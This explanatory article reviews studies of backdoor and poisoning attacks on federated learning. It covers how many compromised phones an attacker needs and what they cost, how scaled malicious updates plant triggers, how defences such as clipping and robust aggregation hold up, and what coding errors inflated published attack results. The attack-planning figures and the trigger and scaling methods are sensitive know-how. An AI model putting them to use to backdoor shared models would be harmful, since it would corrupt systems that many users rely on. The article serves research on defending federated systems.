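| 1 million (0.1%) | 50 | 5% |
| 100,000 (0.01%) | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 (0.01%) | 50 | 0.5% |

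In the first row, the attacker appears about as often as in the simulation with ten malicious clients among 100, but it typically supplies one or two updates out of 1,000 instead of out of ten.

An attacker who needs only one round has a much easier task. Suppose the server samples 1,000 of the billion phones in each of 2,000 rounds. Any given phone then has a 0.2% chance of being selected at least once, so an attacker needs about 350 phones for a 50% chance that at least one is selected, and about 2,300 for a 99% chance. At $25 each, the phones would cost roughly $9,000 or $58,000. The attacker would still have to do the engineering work and scale up the malicious update by a very large factor, but the size of the fleet alone does not protect a server that uses plain averaging. If the server clips updates, being selected once is no longer enough, and the cost argument becomes much stronger.

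Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that phones normally use a different model from the one in training, so an attacker who hasn't broken into a device cannot learn about the global model by querying the app. Such an attacker could poison data with a fixed pattern or rare inputs, but not run A3FL or IBA, which need the current global model. The 0.1% limit is also well below the 0.5% to 1% of clients that were malicious in the original edge-case tests.

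#### What their experiments measured

Shejwalkar and colleagues mainly tested attacks that reduce a model's accuracy on all inputs, not backdoors. They chose these because a loss of a few points would affect every user and could go unnoticed, since the operator does not know what accuracy it would have reached otherwise. These are the accuracies under plain averaging:

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
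| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning, but generous for a model that loses 10 points of accuracy on FEMNIST when 0.01% of clients are malicious. Their results with defences are more convincing. With existing robust aggregation rules, attacks by 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and simple norm clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate methods did. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

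These findings do not transfer directly to backdoors. An attacker who wants to lower general accuracy has to work against every honest update, because all honest clients train on the main task. Honest updates counteract a backdoor for rare inputs much less, since few clients have data that would correct it. The eight malicious clients in the Reddit experiment made up just under 0.01% of the total, so that attack succeeded within the proposed limit for model poisoning. However, the server had no defence, and the scaled updates were so large that clipping would have weakened them severely. The same paper gives two figures for the share of clients that data poisoning needed for a similar result. The higher figure, 2.5%, is 25 times the proposed limit for data poisoning.

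Shejwalkar and colleagues are also optimistic about training between organisations. Data poisoning had no effect in their cross-silo tests, even under plain averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely there because participants are bound by contract and professionals maintain their software. Again, the tests measured general accuracy rather than backdoor success. In *BackFed*, data poisoning alone planted working backdoors when 10% of participants were attackers, the same share as one dishonest hospital in a group of ten. Small groups of organisations are therefore closer to the usual simulations than phone fleets are. Their protection depends on how well each member guards its systems, and contracts do not stop an outsider who breaks into a member's systems.

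### Six backdoor attacks under less favourable conditions

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks: DBA, model replacement, edge-case attacks, Neurotoxin, A3FL and CerP. In CerP, colluding clients jointly prepare their poisoned data. All six attacks ran on images, but only the first four worked with text and tables. The server used FedAvg without a defence and sampled 10 of 100 clients per round. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious.

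One study compared ideal and practical conditions. In the ideal case, data were evenly distributed across clients (except on FEMNIST), all devices were equally fast, and no connections failed. In the practical case, clients had uneven data, slower devices did less training, and some updates never reached the server.

They also changed how to measure success. Instead of reporting only the last round, they calculated the mean and spread of the attack success rate (ASR) over the set $W$ of the last tenth of the rounds:

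$$\mu=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\text{ASR}_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\left(\text{ASR}_t-\mu\right)^2}$$

If a backdoor works perfectly in one round and not at all in the next, its final success rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on when training stops. The new measures give a mean of 50% and a spread of 50 points.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to 100% on many of the data sets. Under practical conditions, the results varied much more:

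| Data | Outcome under practical conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | Edge-case attacks worked consistently; DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | DBA did well at one share of attackers, but main-task accuracy collapsed there; model replacement mostly failed |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Several attacks remained strong, but success could fluctuate widely |
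| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | Even fairly successful attacks could fluctuate widely |
| IMDB and AGNews (film reviews, news) | Several attacks remained strong, and the strongest did little harm to the main task |

DBA's backdoor result on Purchase100 looks successful on its own, but the model had stopped working, and an operator would notice that. The edge-case attack on hospital records and the stronger text attacks are more worrying because they succeeded often and did little damage to the model.

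More attackers did not always produce a stronger backdoor. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks are unreliable under realistic conditions, but chance may also contribute. One malicious client among 100 would participate in about 50 of the 500 rounds in the text and table tasks, and its success near the end could depend heavily on when the server last sampled it. Repeated runs would show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

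It is also unclear which of the practical conditions weakened the attacks. The paper attributes the effect to random participation and to uneven data, devices and connections, but it defines its two settings only by the unevenness, not by participation. The data were not especially uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 compared with the more uneven 0.5 in *BackFed*, so larger differences between clients could give different results.

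The poor performance of model replacement on tabular data needs particular caution. Chen and colleagues exclude scaling from their practical threat model because it can damage the main task and attract attention. But model replacement depends on scaling, and they do not publish the factor they used. If they ran the attack without scaling, its failure is not surprising.

The study's assumptions still favour the attacker in one respect. Even its lowest share of compromised clients, 1%, is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning and 100 times their limit for model poisoning. The study shows that several backdoors survive random sampling in a small population without defences, but it does not test whether they would survive among millions of clients.

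### What federated-learning platforms offer

Chen and colleagues' March 2026 survey of fourteen platforms suggests that testing attacks against plain averaging is reasonable. All fourteen offer FedAvg. Nine also list other algorithms, but these mostly address uneven data or slow convergence rather than attacks. Eleven platforms have no entry for protection against poisoning. Of the other three, IBM's platform lists Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic platform Flower list Krum and Bulyan, a related robust rule.

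The survey classes six of the fourteen frameworks as simulators only. Of the eight suited to real deployments, two list a robust aggregation rule. The survey covers only the features the software provides, so it doesn't show whether operators turn them on. A company could also add its own defence to any of the frameworks.

The survey may also understate the available protection. Twelve platforms offer differential privacy, and the participant-level version clips every update. Clipping is the simplest effective defence against attackers who scale up their updates. Whether an operator benefits depends on the version and the clipping bound it uses.

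Chen and colleagues also use the survey to argue that attackers can't count on secure aggregation to hide scaled updates, since five of the nine industrial platforms in their table do not list it. But three of those five offer homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and two of the three also offer secure multi-party computation. Both techniques can also hide updates from the server, so seven of the nine platforms have some cryptographic way to do this.

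### Errors and unequal settings in published tests

Coding errors can make an attack's results unreliable even when the threat model is well chosen. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues report errors in the official code of several attacks that artificially inflated the reported performance.

According to Dao and colleagues, the most common error is to add the trigger after normalisation. Image classifiers usually rescale pixels before processing them, for example by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25. White, with a brightness of 1, then becomes 2. If the code inserts a patch with the value 1 after this step, the patch is light grey, with a brightness of 0.75. A patch with the value 3 has a brightness of 1.25, which is brighter than white and cannot exist in an ordinary image file.

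The light grey patch is a fairly harmless mistake because an attacker could paint that colour in a real photograph. The second patch is a more serious mistake because the experiment tests a trigger that nobody could use. The error in A3FL's pixel limits raises the same concern.

Other mistakes affect the defence or, as with Neurotoxin, the test data. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detectors, contains a faulty version of the defence DeepSight that miscalculates the distances between clusters. The error made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious updates, so 3DFed looked stealthier than it was.

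Dao and colleagues also found that settings vary widely between studies. The Dirichlet parameter ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, so some studies have much more uneven data than others. Studies also differ in how often the attackers take part, how the server weights clients and whether the malicious clients share one data set.

Each choice may be defensible, but success rates are then hard to compare across papers. Comparisons within a paper can also be misleading, as when DBA compared four attackers with one.

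According to the latest abstract, most attacks also take so much training time and computation that a server deadline could exclude them. But a deadline would do little to stop a client that adds a fixed patch to its data and trains for the usual number of passes.

In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their implementations may contain errors and that a fixed population with 10% malicious clients may not resemble a real deployment. Their tests leave out medical data and time series. Like Chen and colleagues, they criticise unrealistic threat models but assume far more attackers than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible in a phone fleet.

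### Missing evidence from live systems

None of the success rates in this dispute comes from a backdoor found in a deployed model. Even if no such cases had been reported, that would be weak evidence of safety, because an operator who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious input to test and may have no record of individual updates to examine.

Cost is a better reason to expect few attacks on large fleets of devices, but it mainly deters attackers who want money and could commit bank fraud instead. That alternative may not appeal to someone who wants a keyboard to suggest a political slogan, or to a company that wants to damage a competitor.

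Gboard, the main example in the cost argument, has also changed since Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote. Its new system doesn't compute updates on phones, so only the limit on data poisoning still matters there.
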